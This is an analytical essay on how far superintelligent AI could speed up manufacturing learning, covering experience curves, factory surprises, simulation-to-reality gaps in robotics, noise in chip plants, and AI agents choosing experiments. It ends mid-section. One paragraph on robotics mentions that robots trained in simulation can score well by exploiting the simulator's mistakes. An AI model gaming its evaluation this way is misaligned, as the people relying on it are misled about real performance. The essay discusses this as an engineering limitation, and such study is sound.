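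The size of the gain matters more, since a hundredfold shift would bring the divergence forward to about 11 months. The initial doubling time matters just as much, because every figure in the table is proportional to it. Davidson noted in another comment that the analysis assumes all output goes into making more robots and factories, whereas people now reinvest only about 20% and consume the rest. At that rate, each doubling would take five times as long, and the formula would diverge after 22 years with human learning, 10 with the full shift and 11 with the doubled exponent.

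Real growth cannot become infinite, so it must fall below the formula at some point. Forethought estimates that the Earth gets enough sunlight to power about a billion times as many humanoid robots as people have made so far. In the human case, the formula reaches that number about a day and a half before it reaches infinity, when the robots would be doubling every nine hours. Other limits would apply long before that. Factories take time to build, and some of the machines that make robots may become cheaper much more slowly than the robots do, which would hold back everything else. A commenter on Forethought's note pointed out that today's solar panels take one to four years to generate the energy used to make them, so an economy that runs on them could not double faster than that. Another replied that physics does not require it to take that long, since duckweed can double in a day or two.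 But a superintelligence would first have to invent and build a better panel, and the growth equation leaves out the time for that.

The dispute matters far more in a plant whose output stays constant. Suppose the motor plant has made 1,000 motors and makes 1,000 more every day. Cutting labour per motor to an eighth would take 511 days with human learning, 51 days if each new motor counts as ten, and about 22 days if the exponent doubles. Cutting it to a 64th would take more than 700 years with human learning, about 72 years with the tenfold shift, and about 17 months with the doubled exponent. These figures assume that the curve never flattens, which is doubtful over so long a range. But they show that for a mature product, where each doubling of experience takes longer than the last, whether large improvements are practical at all could depend on how steep the curve is.

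### Why experience curves exist

The data cannot show how a superintelligence would change the learning curve, but theories of what causes the curve give some idea of what a superintelligence would have to do to change it. *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* (Muth, 1986) explains the curve as the result of random search. People in a factory keep trying new techniques from a fixed set of possibilities and adopt one whenever it is cheaper than what they have. As the process improves, fewer of the remaining techniques can beat it, so each further improvement takes more attempts to find.

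Suppose a technique's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. One random attempt in ten then finds a cheaper technique when the current cost is 0.1, and one in a hundred does when it is 0.01. After t attempts, the lowest cost found averages 1/(1 + t), so doubling the number of attempts roughly halves the cost, and α is 1.

Real exponents are usually lower. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, explained this by how a product's parts depend on one another. Their model divides a technology into components, which may be physical parts or steps in a process. Each attempt changes one randomly chosen component, which gives new random costs to it and everything that depends on it. The manufacturer keeps the change only if their combined cost falls.

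In the motor plant, a change to the winding tension might also affect how the coils fit into the slots and how the resin flows between them. A new tension is worth having only if all three together become cheaper, and three random changes seldom work out well at once. If the costs are equally likely to take any value, the chance of success falls with the cube of the current cost. Each time cost halves, the next success takes about eight times as many attempts. Eight is three doublings, so α is 1/3. In general, the model gives

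α = 1/(γ × d)

where d is the number of components that change together and γ (gamma) measures how rare very cheap versions of a component are. For a single component, the chance that a new version costs less than c is proportional to c^γ, so a higher γ means that the best versions are harder to find.

We can use this formula to tell which abilities would support Davidson and which would support Kokotajlo. Suppose a superintelligence simulates ten winding designs for every one that it tries physically, and always picks the best of the ten. Each physical trial then counts as ten random attempts, but γ and d don't change, so the curve shifts and its slope stays the same. Even a million simulated designs per trial would only shift the curve, though by enough to cut cost a hundredfold when α is 1/3.

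Better choices about which components to work on also shift the learning curve. The model picks components at random, but in most designs a few improve more slowly than the others and eventually account for nearly all the cost. A superintelligence could work on those alone. McNerney and colleagues give the example of a car's brake system with 13 components. If one component came to dominate the cost, a random search would pick it once in 13 attempts on average, so a search that always picked it could need as few as one-thirteenth of the attempts.

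To make the curve steeper, a superintelligence would have to lower γ or d. It could lower γ by proposing better designs, but only if its advantage over human engineers grew as good designs became rarer. For example, it might be ten times as likely as an engineer to find a design that halves the cost and a hundred times as likely to find one that quarters it. If it were ten times as likely to beat any given cost, each of its attempts would again count as ten, and the slope would not change. McNerney and colleagues write that γ depends partly on "the collective effectiveness of inventors", so their model allows for a lower γ, but they consider γ hard to measure.

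Lowering d may be more practical. The motor plant could buy coils already sealed in resin, so that changing the winding tension no longer affected a later step. If this reduced d from three to two, α would rise from 1/3 to 1/2, and a thousandfold increase in attempts would cut cost to about a thirtieth instead of a tenth. Human engineers already simplify products this way, sometimes accepting extra weight or material, and a superintelligence could presumably find more opportunities. *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, an empirical study of many technologies, supports the claim that dependence between parts slows improvement.

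Muth's version also accounts for plateaus. Someone who searches a fixed set of techniques will eventually find the best one, and then cost stops falling. The ten-year-olds would search a very small set, which might not include any way to build a working robot. Human engineers search a much larger set, and a superintelligence might search an even larger one. All three learning curves could have the same slope for a while and then level off at very different costs, which is close to Davidson's final position.

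All these models represent human design crudely. McNerney and colleagues say that an intelligent designer should do better than random search by using science and past designs. If every attempt started from the current design and had a constant chance of lowering its cost by 5%, cost would fall by a constant percentage per attempt, which is much faster than any experience curve. Human engineers do start from the current design, yet their results usually look like experience curves, so improvements evidently get harder to find even for people searching intelligently. This partly supports Davidson's view that the difficulty is in the technology, though it could also be in the engineers.

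*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) criticises the same models for ignoring the exchange between science and technology, which can add possibilities that nobody was searching before. It also describes a simulation by Arthur and Polak in which complex logic circuits emerged only after circuits of intermediate complexity. This is a reason to doubt that a superintelligence could always go straight to the best design, at least where it can't work out the intermediate steps on paper. The builders of the rope bridge could work them out because the physics of ropes is simple and well understood.

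### Comparing firms and running a direct test

Kokotajlo predicted that data on car companies would show somewhat different slopes for each one. Davidson agreed but expected the differences to disappear once each company had increased its production by several factors of ten. Until then, two companies with the same exponent could appear to learn at different rates because one had started with more experience.

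Suppose two firms both have an exponent of 1/3, but one begins with know-how from an earlier product equivalent to building 1,000 motors. Between its 100th and 1,000th motors, the beginner lowers its cost by 54%. The experienced firm lowers its cost by only 18% over the same range, because its effective experience rises from 1,100 to 2,000 motors. It looks like a much slower learner, although its costs are lower throughout. Between the 10,000th and 100,000th motors, the beginner's cost falls by 54% and the experienced firm's by 52%, so the apparent difference almost disappears.

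Firms also differ for reasons unrelated to ability. Dutton and Thomas (1984) reviewed more than 200 studies of experience curves and sorted the causes of improvement by whether they came from inside or outside the firm and whether they arose by themselves or from deliberate effort. A motor maker's costs might fall because its operators get practice, its engineers run experiments or a supplier brings out a better winding machine. A more intelligent manager could run better experiments but might have no effect on the supplier. Dutton, Thomas and Butler (1984), in *The History of Progress Functions as a Managerial Technology*, found that applied researchers frequently ignored such conditions when they used the curve.

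The evidence from earlier industries is mixed. Searle found that the speed at which costs fell varied more between wartime shipyards than between ship types within a yard, which fits Kokotajlo's prediction. But Irwin and Klenow found that Japanese chipmakers learned at the same rate as others. We could infer little about a superintelligence even from a clear result, because well-run and badly run firms both employ human engineers.

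A direct test would compare how many physical trials different learners need to reach each of several targets. Suppose human engineers need 80 batches of resin to halve the share of defective motors, 640 to cut it to a quarter and 5,120 to cut it to an eighth. An AI system that needed 8, 64 and 512 batches would have shifted the curve, because it needs a tenth as many batches as the engineers at every target. One that needed 28, 80 and 226 would have a steeper curve, because its advantage over the engineers grows from about 3 times to 8 times and then 23 times. Testing only the first target would be misleading, because the system with the steeper curve needs more batches there than the system with the shifted curve.

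Researchers could start on such a test before a superintelligence exists. They could give successive generations of AI the same manufacturing problem, with the same equipment and starting information, and count trials instead of units made. The test would have to continue until the easy improvements ran out, and include problems that human engineers have worked on for years without progress, because a plateau would show up there. If newer systems kept a constant lead over older ones, that would support Davidson's view, while a lead that widened with each harder target would support Kokotajlo's. Researchers would still have to extrapolate the result to a superintelligence, but they would be working from measurements of machines that differ mainly in ability instead of a comparison with ten-year-olds.

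## How much can be learned before physical trials begin

When theory or simulation makes a physical trial unnecessary, it saves all the time the trial would have taken. A superintelligence could calculate far more in advance than any engineering team, so its intelligence may help most with learning before doing. How much time this saves depends on how predictable the process is, and on whether the preventable problems are the ones that take longest to find and fix.

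### Why laboratory work sped up some drug processes and not others

A company that has found a useful drug still has to work out how to make it in quantity. It can do much of this work in a laboratory, or start early in the plant that will produce the drug. *Knowledge, Integration, and the Locus of Learning* (Pisano, 1994) compared 23 such projects. Some were for traditional drugs, which chemists make through a series of reactions, and others were for biotechnology drugs, which usually come from living cells. The traditional drug projects finished sooner when they emphasized laboratory experiments more. In biotechnology, more laboratory work did not seem to shorten development.

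Pisano explained the difference by the depth of knowledge in each field. Chemists understood their processes well enough for a result in a flask to tell them what would happen in a factory, whereas people often described biotechnology processes as more of an art than a science. The speed of a chemical reaction, for example, usually follows the Arrhenius equation

k = A × e^(−E/(R × T))

where k is the reaction rate constant, T is the absolute temperature, R is a known physical constant, and A and E are two numbers that belong to the particular reaction. A chemist who measures k at two temperatures can solve for A and E, then predict the rate at temperatures nobody has tried.

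The amount of protein a tank of cells makes depends on temperature, oxygen, nutrients and stirring all at once, and stirring works differently in a large tank. No equation with two unknown numbers predicts it. Without a theory, the company would have to fill in a table by experiment. Ten settings for each of the four conditions make 10,000 combinations, and a single run might take two weeks. People use experience to skip most of them, but they cannot calculate the results of the rest from two measurements, as the chemist can.

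The motor plant needs both kinds of knowledge. The torque of a new motor is about as easy to calculate as the speed of a chemical reaction, but the flow of a new resin between thousands of wires is harder to predict, more like the behavior of the tank of cells.

Pisano's comparison is small and shows only a correlation. Companies may have done more laboratory work on the projects they already understood best. Biotechnology was also young in 1994, so its need for learning in the plant may have come from what people knew at the time rather than anything permanent about cells. A superintelligence might find the missing theory, and if it could do so from existing data, it could turn a field like biotechnology into one like chemistry before running any trials. But chemists built their theories on more than a century of measurements, and a new theory of cells may need many new measurements too.

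### Problems that appeared only in the factory

Even engineers who understand a machine well can fail to predict how it will behave in a factory. *How "Learning by Doing" is Done* (von Hippel and Tyre, 1995) traced problems with two new machines that a large computer maker had developed for its own plants. One used a laser to inspect dots of solder paste on circuit boards, and the other placed components on the dots. When the study began, one machine had been in use for 18 months and the other for two years. Factory staff had reported 27 problems that were serious enough to repair and whose causes engineers had identified. Neither the designers nor the users had known about 22 of them in advance.

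| Where the relevant information was during the design work | Surprise problems |
|---|---|
| In the design laboratory, but nobody used it | 10 |
| In the factory, but the designers did not know it | 5 |
| Nowhere yet, because the machine's users later discovered or changed something | 5 |
| Nowhere yet, because other engineers later changed another part of the process | 2 |

The machine that placed components used a camera to find metal patterns on each board. The sample boards the factory had sent the designers were all green, but some of the boards in production were light yellow, and the camera could not pick out the patterns on them. The factory staff knew that the colour varied but didn't realise that it mattered. The designers also tested the machine with adhesive tape instead of solder paste, because using solder would have meant setting up the laboratory to handle hazardous materials.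 In the factory, the firm little mounds of paste pushed components sideways.

In principle, the designers could have foreseen 15 of the 22 surprises, or 68%, because the information already existed. Von Hippel and Tyre explain that this would have been hard because a circuit board has many properties, including colour, weight, flexibility and chemical composition, and almost any of them might interfere with some part of a machine. Which ones matter also depends on the design, and designs change. For example, colour began to matter when the engineers chose to use a camera, and yellow boards became a problem only because the camera and lighting they chose could not handle yellow.

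A superintelligence should do this work very well. If the board and the machine each had 200 relevant properties, there would be 40,000 pairs to consider. No human team would go through them all after each change to the design, but an AI could. It would also know to ask the factory how much its boards varied. Sometimes it would still need a physical trial, because it could recognise that solder paste might push a component sideways without knowing how far. But somebody could buy paste and test that in an afternoon, long before the machine was finished.

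The 68% may be too high an estimate of what could be foreseen. A cause looks more predictable once somebody has found it. The study also left out undiagnosed problems, which may have been the hardest to predict.

On the other hand, an AI that ran the whole plant might have avoided some of the other seven surprises. In one case, engineers thinned the plastic coating on the boards to spread solder flux more evenly. The inspection laser then passed through the coating and measured metal inside the board. An AI responsible for both the coating and the laser could have checked for this before making the change. In another, operators complained that a command they used constantly was deep in a menu. An AI that controlled the machine directly would not have needed the menu.

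The share of time saved would probably be smaller than the share of problems prevented. Most of the mismatches that existed from the start showed up within a month of installation, while improvements based on users' experience came later. An AI that had foreseen all 15 would have spared the plant a difficult first month and the repair time, but it would still have had to deal with the later problems as they arose. The plant would also have an unusual experience curve, with defects starting low and then falling slowly, because the easy problems would never have occurred.

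Better reasoning could also speed up the repairs. In *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations*, Tyre and von Hippel (1997) found that different settings contain different clues to what is wrong with a new machine. In the yellow-board case, the development engineers had to visit the factory to find the cause. An AI with access to the factory's camera footage and the laboratory's test records could have compared the two within minutes of the first failure.

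### Why simulated physics differs from real physics

Von Hippel and Tyre point out that if a simulation of the factory were complete and accurate, every unexpected failure would happen in the laboratory instead. Their example is flight simulators so accurate that airlines can count the hours pilots spend in them as flight time. But the builders of such a simulator can usually measure how the real aircraft flies. A simulator for the motor plant's new line of bent copper bars would have to predict what happens on a line that nobody has run.

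Robotics offers some of the clearest measurements of how far simulation can be trusted, because researchers can train a robot in simulation and then count how often it succeeds at the same task in reality. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reviews why simulated and real results differ. Contact is one of the main causes. When two parts touch, their surfaces deform, the friction between them changes with speed, and they can switch between sticking, slipping and separating. To run quickly, simulators usually treat the parts as rigid and reduce the contact to a few points or springs. A simulated gripper may therefore hold a part that a real one would drop.

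Soft materials are harder still to simulate, since a wire or a sheet of insulation can bend in countless ways. Simulators also tend to leave out wear and changes in temperature, so a robot that learned to lift simulated rotors with new gripper pads might drop real ones once the pads had worn smooth. More computing power helps with some of this because it lets a simulator calculate motion in smaller time steps. It helps much less with chaotic processes such as turbulent flow, where tiny initial differences grow until no model can reproduce the exact result.

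Aljalbout and colleagues also warn that a robot trained in simulation can score well by exploiting the simulator's mistakes. Searching for the best design in simulation can run into the same problem, which gets worse as the search gets larger. Suppose an AI simulates a million winding designs and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost. If the true costs follow a bell curve and the simulator's errors are typically as large as the real differences between designs, on average only half of the winner's predicted advantage over the average design will be real, and the rest will be simulator error. The winner will be no better than the best of about 2,000 designs in a perfect simulator. The AI could recover some of the loss by building several of the top designs and comparing them, but that requires physical trials.

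### How well simulated practice carries over to real robots

Researchers can train robots in simulators they know to be inaccurate. In the most common method, domain randomisation, they train the robot in many versions of the simulation, with different values for whatever they are unsure of. If nobody knows how slippery the motor plant's copper wire is, a robot can practise with thousands of simulated wires, some slippery and some rough, until it can handle them all. The real wire is then likely to resemble one of them. *Sim-to-Real Gentle Manipulation of Deformable and Fragile Objects with Stress-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this method to soft objects such as tofu by varying their friction and stiffness.

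Another method is to record where a real machine departs from the simulation and train a neural network to predict the difference. Aljalbout and colleagues describe such a correction for the air forces on fast drones. A learned world model replaces some or all of the physical equations with a network trained on recordings to predict what usually happens next. It can capture effects that nobody knows how to write as equations, but its predictions become unreliable in situations unlike those in the recordings. The model may not need to be accurate everywhere, though. Aljalbout and colleagues cite experiments in which models that were most accurate near successful behaviour led to better control than models that were equally accurate in all situations.

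Simulated practice works best for walking and flying. Aljalbout and colleagues note that drones trained in simulation have beaten human champions at racing. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) reports that simulated practice has led to widespread industrial use of walking robots but remains difficult for robot hands. A walking robot touches the world mainly with its feet, whereas a hand turning a part between its fingers makes and breaks many small contacts.

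Two projects show how much performance robots lose when they move from simulation to real assembly and handling. In *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026), a controller for a robot arm practised in simulation, mostly from starting positions where it succeeded about half the time. Researchers then trained a second controller to copy the first using only camera images, and ran it on a real arm without real-world practice. *DexSim2Real* (2026) used an AI model to adjust the randomisation of its simulation and compared the results with those of ordinary randomisation.

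| Work | Task | Success in simulation | Success in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Balanced Data Diet* | Fitting a gear between two others | 96% | 94% |
| *A Balanced Data Diet* | Putting a rod in a hole | 93% | 61% |
| *A Balanced Data Diet* | Screwing a nut onto a bolt | 89% | 37.5% |
| *DexSim2Real*, adjusted randomisation | Picking up and placing an object | 97% | 92% |
| *DexSim2Real*, adjusted randomisation | Stacking | 93% | 86% |
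| *DexSim2Real*, ordinary randomisation | Picking up and placing an object | 93% | 71.5% |
| *DexSim2Real*, ordinary randomisation | Stacking | 88.5% | 58% |

The success rate on the gear task barely fell between simulation and reality, while the rate on the nut task fell by more than half. The nut has to turn about six and a half times around the bolt, which leaves many chances for a small error in friction to matter. A simulator can also rank tasks correctly and still be a poor guide to how often the robot will succeed. The gap between the nut and the gear was only seven percentage points in simulation, but more than 56 in reality. A plant manager could have relied on the simulation to choose which task to automate first, but not to predict whether the nut station would work.

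Five-fingered robot hands have made progress too. In *Play2Perfect*, Lum, Kedia and colleagues (2026) first trained a simulated hand to turn a thousand simple objects to random positions. The hand then practised with computer drawings of an assembly, and learned each new task in two to five hours of simulated training. With no physical practice, a real hand fitted pegs into holes with half a millimetre of clearance 60% of the time, and succeeded more than half the time at screwing in a table leg and at assembling a beam from several parts. The researchers enlarged some of the parts to suit the hand, and made only 10 or 20 attempts at each task.

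Other results are much weaker. In *AffordSim* (2026), the best of five methods succeeded in only 25% of 40 attempts at tasks such as pouring and hanging up a mug. But the ranking of the methods and the relative difficulty of the tasks were similar in simulation, so the simulator was probably not the main cause of failure. *DEXTERA* (2026) found that adding real examples to the simulated ones raised average success from 29% to 62% across six combinations of task and robot, which suggests the simulation was missing a good deal.

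None of these robots would be good enough for a motor plant, where a station that failed once in a hundred attempts would stop the line many times a day. But they were far from superintelligent. A person who had only used a simulated bolt would notice the first time a real nut slipped, and would grip it harder. A superintelligence using the same simulators should therefore do better than these figures, though the figures don't show how much better. A robot that succeeds even 40% of the time without any practice on real hardware also has a good starting point for that practice. Reed's doubt that simulation can replace missing experience therefore seems too strong for fitting gears, but more reasonable for screwing on nuts.

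### How much measurement a better simulator would need

AI labour could make simulators much more accurate if their flaws remain mainly because people have not had time to fix them. Forethought expects AI systems to build virtual tasks that closely resemble real ones, using information from the internet, paid experts and companies that already use AI. More speculatively, it suggests that they could create highly accurate simulations of entire workflows. With enough computing power, an AI could write more detailed models of contact than today's and build a virtual copy of every machine in the motor plant. It would also need numbers that programming alone cannot supply, such as how slippery the plant's wire is.

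When a simulation's equations are right and only some of its numbers are missing, calibrating it may take little data. If single measurements of the wire's friction typically vary by 10%, the average of 100 will be accurate to about 1%, provided their errors are independent. If the simulation had 50 such unknowns, it would need 5,000 measurements, which a robot making one a minute could finish in about three and a half days.

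More measurements do not help if the simulator models the process incorrectly. *ConCent* (2026) notes that both parameter estimation and randomisation have fundamental limits when a simulator misrepresents how objects touch. Suppose the simulator models a copper bar as sliding along the smooth wall of its slot, but a tiny burr on the edge of the steel catches the real bar. No friction value will make the simulated bar behave like the real one. Somebody has to discover the burr. A superintelligence might suspect it much sooner than an engineer would and could then confirm it with a single photograph, while a less able learner might collect thousands of friction measurements without finding it.

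Some measurements are also slow. A simulator needs data on aged resin to predict how the resin will age over 15 years, and the plant may have to wait seven months for that data. The AI might be able to reuse the data for every later motor with the same resin, but not for a resin with new chemistry.

Aircraft design and drug development show how much these differences matter. Boeing built and tested about 77 wings when it developed the 767, which first flew in 1981, but only 11 for the 787, which first flew in 2009, because it did most of the 787 work by simulation. The equations for airflow are well known, and engineers could check their approximations against decades of wind tunnel data. Drug developers also use simulation, along with tests on cells and animals, but about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail to win approval. Nobody has equations that predict how a human body will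 respond to a new molecule. Pisano found a similar difference between chemistry and biotechnology.

Even a very successful simulator can depend on many earlier trials. The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests before it stopped in 1992, and then relied on simulation and smaller experiments to judge whether its weapons still worked. Its scientists could compare their models with the records of those explosions, and they mostly had to assess designs close to ones they had already tested. A superintelligence developing the motor with a new magnet material would have no such records, though it could make and test small samples for far less than a nuclear test cost.

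Researchers could directly test how much of this measurement can be replaced by intelligence. Before a new production line starts, they could give an AI system the drawings, samples of the materials and an allowance of, say, 1,000 measurements. The system would write down the faults it expected in the first six months and the yield it expected each week. The researchers would keep these predictions from the plant's engineers, so that nobody could use them to prevent the faults, and later count the faults the system had predicted, those it had missed and its false alarms. They could repeat this on other lines with newer AI systems and the same allowance. If the newer systems predicted many more of the faults, even on processes that nobody had run before, greater intelligence would evidently be replacing physical trials. If they improved only when they could take more measurements, the plant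 would still have to wait for the data, however capable the system was.

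## How much can be learned from each physical trial

After simulation has ruled out what it can, the motor plant still has to run physical trials, and its pace depends on how many it needs. Yudkowsky's argument about learning from few observations also implies a minimum number of trials. Finding the right process setting among a million takes about 20 bits of information, and a pass-or-fail trial provides at most one bit. A learner with no prior knowledge therefore needs at least 20 such trials, however intelligent it is.

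It may need far more, because a trial provides a full bit only when passing and failing are equally likely. Suppose the resin bubbles above some unknown oven temperature. A test in the middle of the possible range rules out half the temperatures, whichever way it turns out. But if only one combination of settings works, and a failure gives no hint of where it is, the plant has to try about 500,000 of the million combinations on average. A trial whose chance of success is p provides, on average,

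H(p) = −p × log2(p) − (1 − p) × log2(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 when p is one half, 0.08 when p is one in a hundred and 0.01 when p is one in a thousand. Someone who tries long shots usually learns only that another long shot has failed.

Richer measurement reduces the number of trials. The plant could count the bubbles in each motor instead of recording a pass or a fail. What it learns then depends on noise, the random variation that makes results differ even when nobody has changed anything. Let S be the standard deviation of the true results among the settings still under consideration, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. By a formula of Claude Shannon's, one measured number provides at most

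½ × log2(1 + S²/σ²)

bits. If S is ten times σ, that is 3.3 bits, and six trials might be enough to pick out one setting in a million. If σ is five times S, it is less than 0.03 bits, and the plant needs at least 700 trials.

Prior knowledge helps too. If the chemistry of the resin rules out 999 settings in every 1,000 before the first trial, the trials need to supply only 10 bits of information instead of 20. Knowledge also makes each result more useful, since a measurement can distinguish two settings only if the learner can work out that they would give different results. A bubble near the oven's heater means little to someone who doesn't know how heat moves through the motor.

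### Noise in chip plants

Most improvements in a mature factory are small compared with its ordinary variation. Suppose a new version of one step in a chip plant raises yield by one percentage point, while yields vary from wafer to wafer with a standard deviation of five points. To compare the old version with the new, the plant needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/Δ²

wafers of each, where σ is the standard deviation and Δ is the improvement. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% if the change does nothing, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. With σ = 5 and Δ = 1, n comes to about 390. An improvement of half a point would take four times as many, because n depends on the square of Δ.

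In *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1995), Bohn estimated how much this problem slowed real plants. He obtained the yields of individual wafers from five plants, two of which supplied data from several stages of production. He then simulated engineers' usual test, in which they split a batch of about 25 wafers, gave half the new treatment and processed all the wafers identically at every other step. He drew wafers at random from ordinary batches to see how large a difference between the halves would arise by chance.

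Engineers told Bohn that most improvements after a product's first year raised yield by 0.5% to 3%. If they had adopted whatever looked better, they would have rejected a real 3% improvement between 18.5% and 40.5% of the time, depending on the plant. For a 1% improvement, the range was 37.5% to 47%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Bohn estimated that a 90% chance of detecting a 1% improvement would require 41 batches in the best case and 630 in the worst. A product might run at 20 batches a week, in which case the experiment would use its entire output for between two weeks and seven months.

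These figures are from a small sample of plants in the early 1990s and may not describe current ones, but they show that noise depends heavily on how people run a plant. Two of the five made the same product by the same process, yet one needed 148 batches for the test and the other needed 50. Two years later, the first plant needed 41.

### What intelligence can do about noise

A superintelligence could reduce the noise in its results by measuring the effect of each change sooner. A finished wafer has been through several hundred steps, and Bohn counted about 1,000 variables that engineers could control and a similar number in the environment. If the AI inspected each wafer right after the altered step, variation from later steps would not affect the comparison. This works only if the early measurement predicts the final yield well.

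The AI could also correct for variation whose causes it had recorded. If machine wear, humidity and the supplier's batch together explained three-quarters of the variance in yield, the unexplained standard deviation would fall from 5 points to 2.5, and the number of wafers needed of each version would fall from 390 to about 98. Engineers can already do this calculation, but a superintelligence might recognise causes they had overlooked, provided somebody had measured them.

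Better experimental design could save even more. Testing ten changes separately, with 390 wafers of each version, would take 7,800 wafers. Instead, the AI could apply each change to half of a single set of 780 wafers, in combinations chosen so that no two changes always appeared together. All 780 wafers would then provide evidence about all ten changes. Statisticians have used such designs for about a century. They work best when the changes don't interact, but Bohn noted that the variables in chipmaking interact in complicated ways. An AI that understood the process could predict which interactions mattered and test only those.

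The AI also does not need to be sure about every change. Suppose a plant has 100 possible changes, half of which would raise yield by one point and half of which would lower it by one. If it tests each on 24 wafers and adopts whatever looks better, it will be right about 69% of the time. It will adopt about 34 good changes and 16 bad ones, for a gain of nearly 19 points from 2,400 wafers. The same wafers would be enough for only three careful experiments, which would find about one improvement in total. Plants that insist on proof may therefore learn much more slowly than the noise requires. But a plant that adopted changes on such weak evidence wouldn't know which of its 50 changes had helped, so it could pass on few reliable lessons to a plant that worked differently. A change that looked harmless in the test could also do damage months later.

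If dust settles on wafers at random, no analysis of their yields can predict where the next speck will land. The AI can ask for cleaner air or a particle detector, but a superintelligence with only the yields of 24 wafers has no more evidence than an engineer with the same data. It can do better only by drawing on other knowledge or choosing a better experiment.

### Engineers against algorithms

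The best-known comparison of people and machines at this kind of problem used a simulated chipmaking step, where noise was not an obstacle. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023), from the chipmaking equipment company Lam Research, turned process development into a game. Each player had to find a recipe for etching a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide with plasma, by choosing the pressure, electrical power, gas flows, temperature and other settings. A simulator returned measurements of the hole and a picture of its cross-section. Each recipe cost an imaginary $1,000, and each batch of recipes another $1,000, so players aimed to reach the target in as few trials as possible.

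Only about one random recipe in 33,000 met the target, so a player needed roughly 15 bits of information to find one. The best of six professional engineers spent $105,000 and tried 84 recipes. That is less than 0.2 bits per recipe, even though each trial returned several measurements and a picture. A much better learner could, in principle, have finished far sooner. But the engineers couldn't calculate what each recipe would do, and a learner who can't do that can't choose trials that split the remaining possibilities evenly.

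All six engineers had doctorates. Those with more than seven years of experience spent about half as much as those with less than one year to make the same progress, so knowing earlier processes evidently reduced the number of trials they needed on a new one.

Kanarik and colleagues then gave the game to three algorithms that used Bayesian optimisation. Such an algorithm fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next trial, favouring settings where the model predicts good results or its predictions are still uncertain. The algorithms started with no information about plasma. Each played 100 times, and only 13 of the 300 attempts cost less than the best engineer's. The researchers let one unsuccessful run continue, and it reached the target at a cost of $739,000.

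The comparison was a little unfair to the algorithms, because they did not use the pictures and, after an initial set, submitted one recipe at a time. A single recipe cost $2,000 including the batch charge, while the engineers averaged four per batch, at $1,250 each. But the gap between the engineers and the algorithms was too wide for this price difference alone to explain.

The cheapest method was to let the engineer start and an algorithm finish. The engineer progressed quickly at first, then struggled to meet all the requirements at once. If he handed over his results at the best moment and told the algorithm which range of settings to search, the best algorithm typically reached the target for a total of $52,000. Handing over too early made most attempts cost more than if he had worked alone, and waiting too long wasted money on trials the algorithm would have chosen better. Limiting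 the range made a random recipe about 90 times as likely to succeed, which is worth 6.5 of the 15 bits.

A superintelligence could use knowledge of plasma and numerical search together from the first trial, instead of handing over from one to the other. The game therefore suggests that it could at least match the combination, which reached the target at about half the best engineer's cost, and perhaps do much better. But the game covered only one process with one target, and the researchers chose a simulator partly to avoid the uncontrolled variation of real wafers and instruments. In a plant as noisy as some that Bohn studied, part of the saving could disappear because even a perfectly chosen recipe would need repeated trials. Kanarik and colleagues also expected that developers would always need some new data close to the target, where small interactions between settings become important.

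Gu, Ying and colleagues (2025) later reported a much larger improvement in *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond*. They trained one neural network to imitate an etching machine and another to work backwards from a desired result to a recipe. After practising on the imitation, the second network needed five rounds with the machine itself. They compared this with at least 20 rounds for the earlier partnership and 84 for a senior engineer.

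The comparison is weak because the machine was a simulation, the data were artificial, and the figures of 20 and 84 came from the earlier paper rather than from players facing the same task. The five rounds also leave out the data used to train the imitation. A plant that needed 1,000 real trials to build such an imitation would save time only if it could reuse the imitation for many later recipes. The same method needed five rounds for a simulated film-deposition process, but there any centre thickness between 100 and 2,000 nanometres was acceptable.

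### Language models that choose the trials

The algorithms in the etching game lacked knowledge, and language models can supply it. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) argues that these systems should be judged by whether they beat established methods like Bayesian optimisation, since beating random search is easy. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *VPEvolve* for lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on a chip.

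The light blurs the printed shapes, so engineers distort the mask to compensate. They control these corrections with recipes of up to tens of thousands of lines, and fixing one spot often makes another worse. VPEvolve edits the recipe, runs it through commercial simulation software and checks where the printed edges miss their intended positions. The language model then notes what the edit did, under what conditions, and what might disprove its explanation. It consults these notes before the next trial.

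Li and colleagues tested the system on 20 small pieces of circuit layout, with ten trials for each. The table shows the largest printing error in each piece, averaged over all 20.

| Method | Largest error after ten trials | Calls to the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 20.2 nm | – |
| Bayesian optimisation | 19.8 nm | 0 |
| Simple language-model agent | 18.4 nm | 455 |
| ACE, an agent that revises its own instructions | 18.3 nm | 1,833 |
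| ReAct, the best of the six other agents | 17.1 nm | 524 |
| VPEvolve | 10.5 nm | 1,295 |

Bayesian optimisation did badly partly because it could only adjust settings chosen in advance, whereas the agents could add new rules for particular shapes. The differences between the agents are more informative, since they had the same editing options and the same number of trials. VPEvolve reduced the error by 48%, while the best of the other agents reduced it by 15%. ACE called the model more often than VPEvolve but reduced the error less, so more computation doesn't explain the difference. The way a learner interprets its trials can apparently matter as much as the number of trials it runs.

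The benefit varied widely with the task. On one layer of the circuit, VPEvolve cut the average error by 71%, from 18.3 to 5.4 nanometres, but on another by only 29%. The system ran once on each layout, so some of the variation may be luck. The trials were unusually informative, because the software reported the position of every large error without noise. When a real motor fails on the test bench, engineers can seldom see exactly where and why.

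### An agent on a real machine

In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent based on Anthropic's Claude models control of real equipment. The agent had to make an X-ray mirror from 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers, each pair 6.85 nanometres thick. It wrote recipes for a sputtering machine, which knocks atoms off a block of material so that they settle on a glass plate. The researchers decided in advance to accept an error of up to 3% in each pair's thickness.

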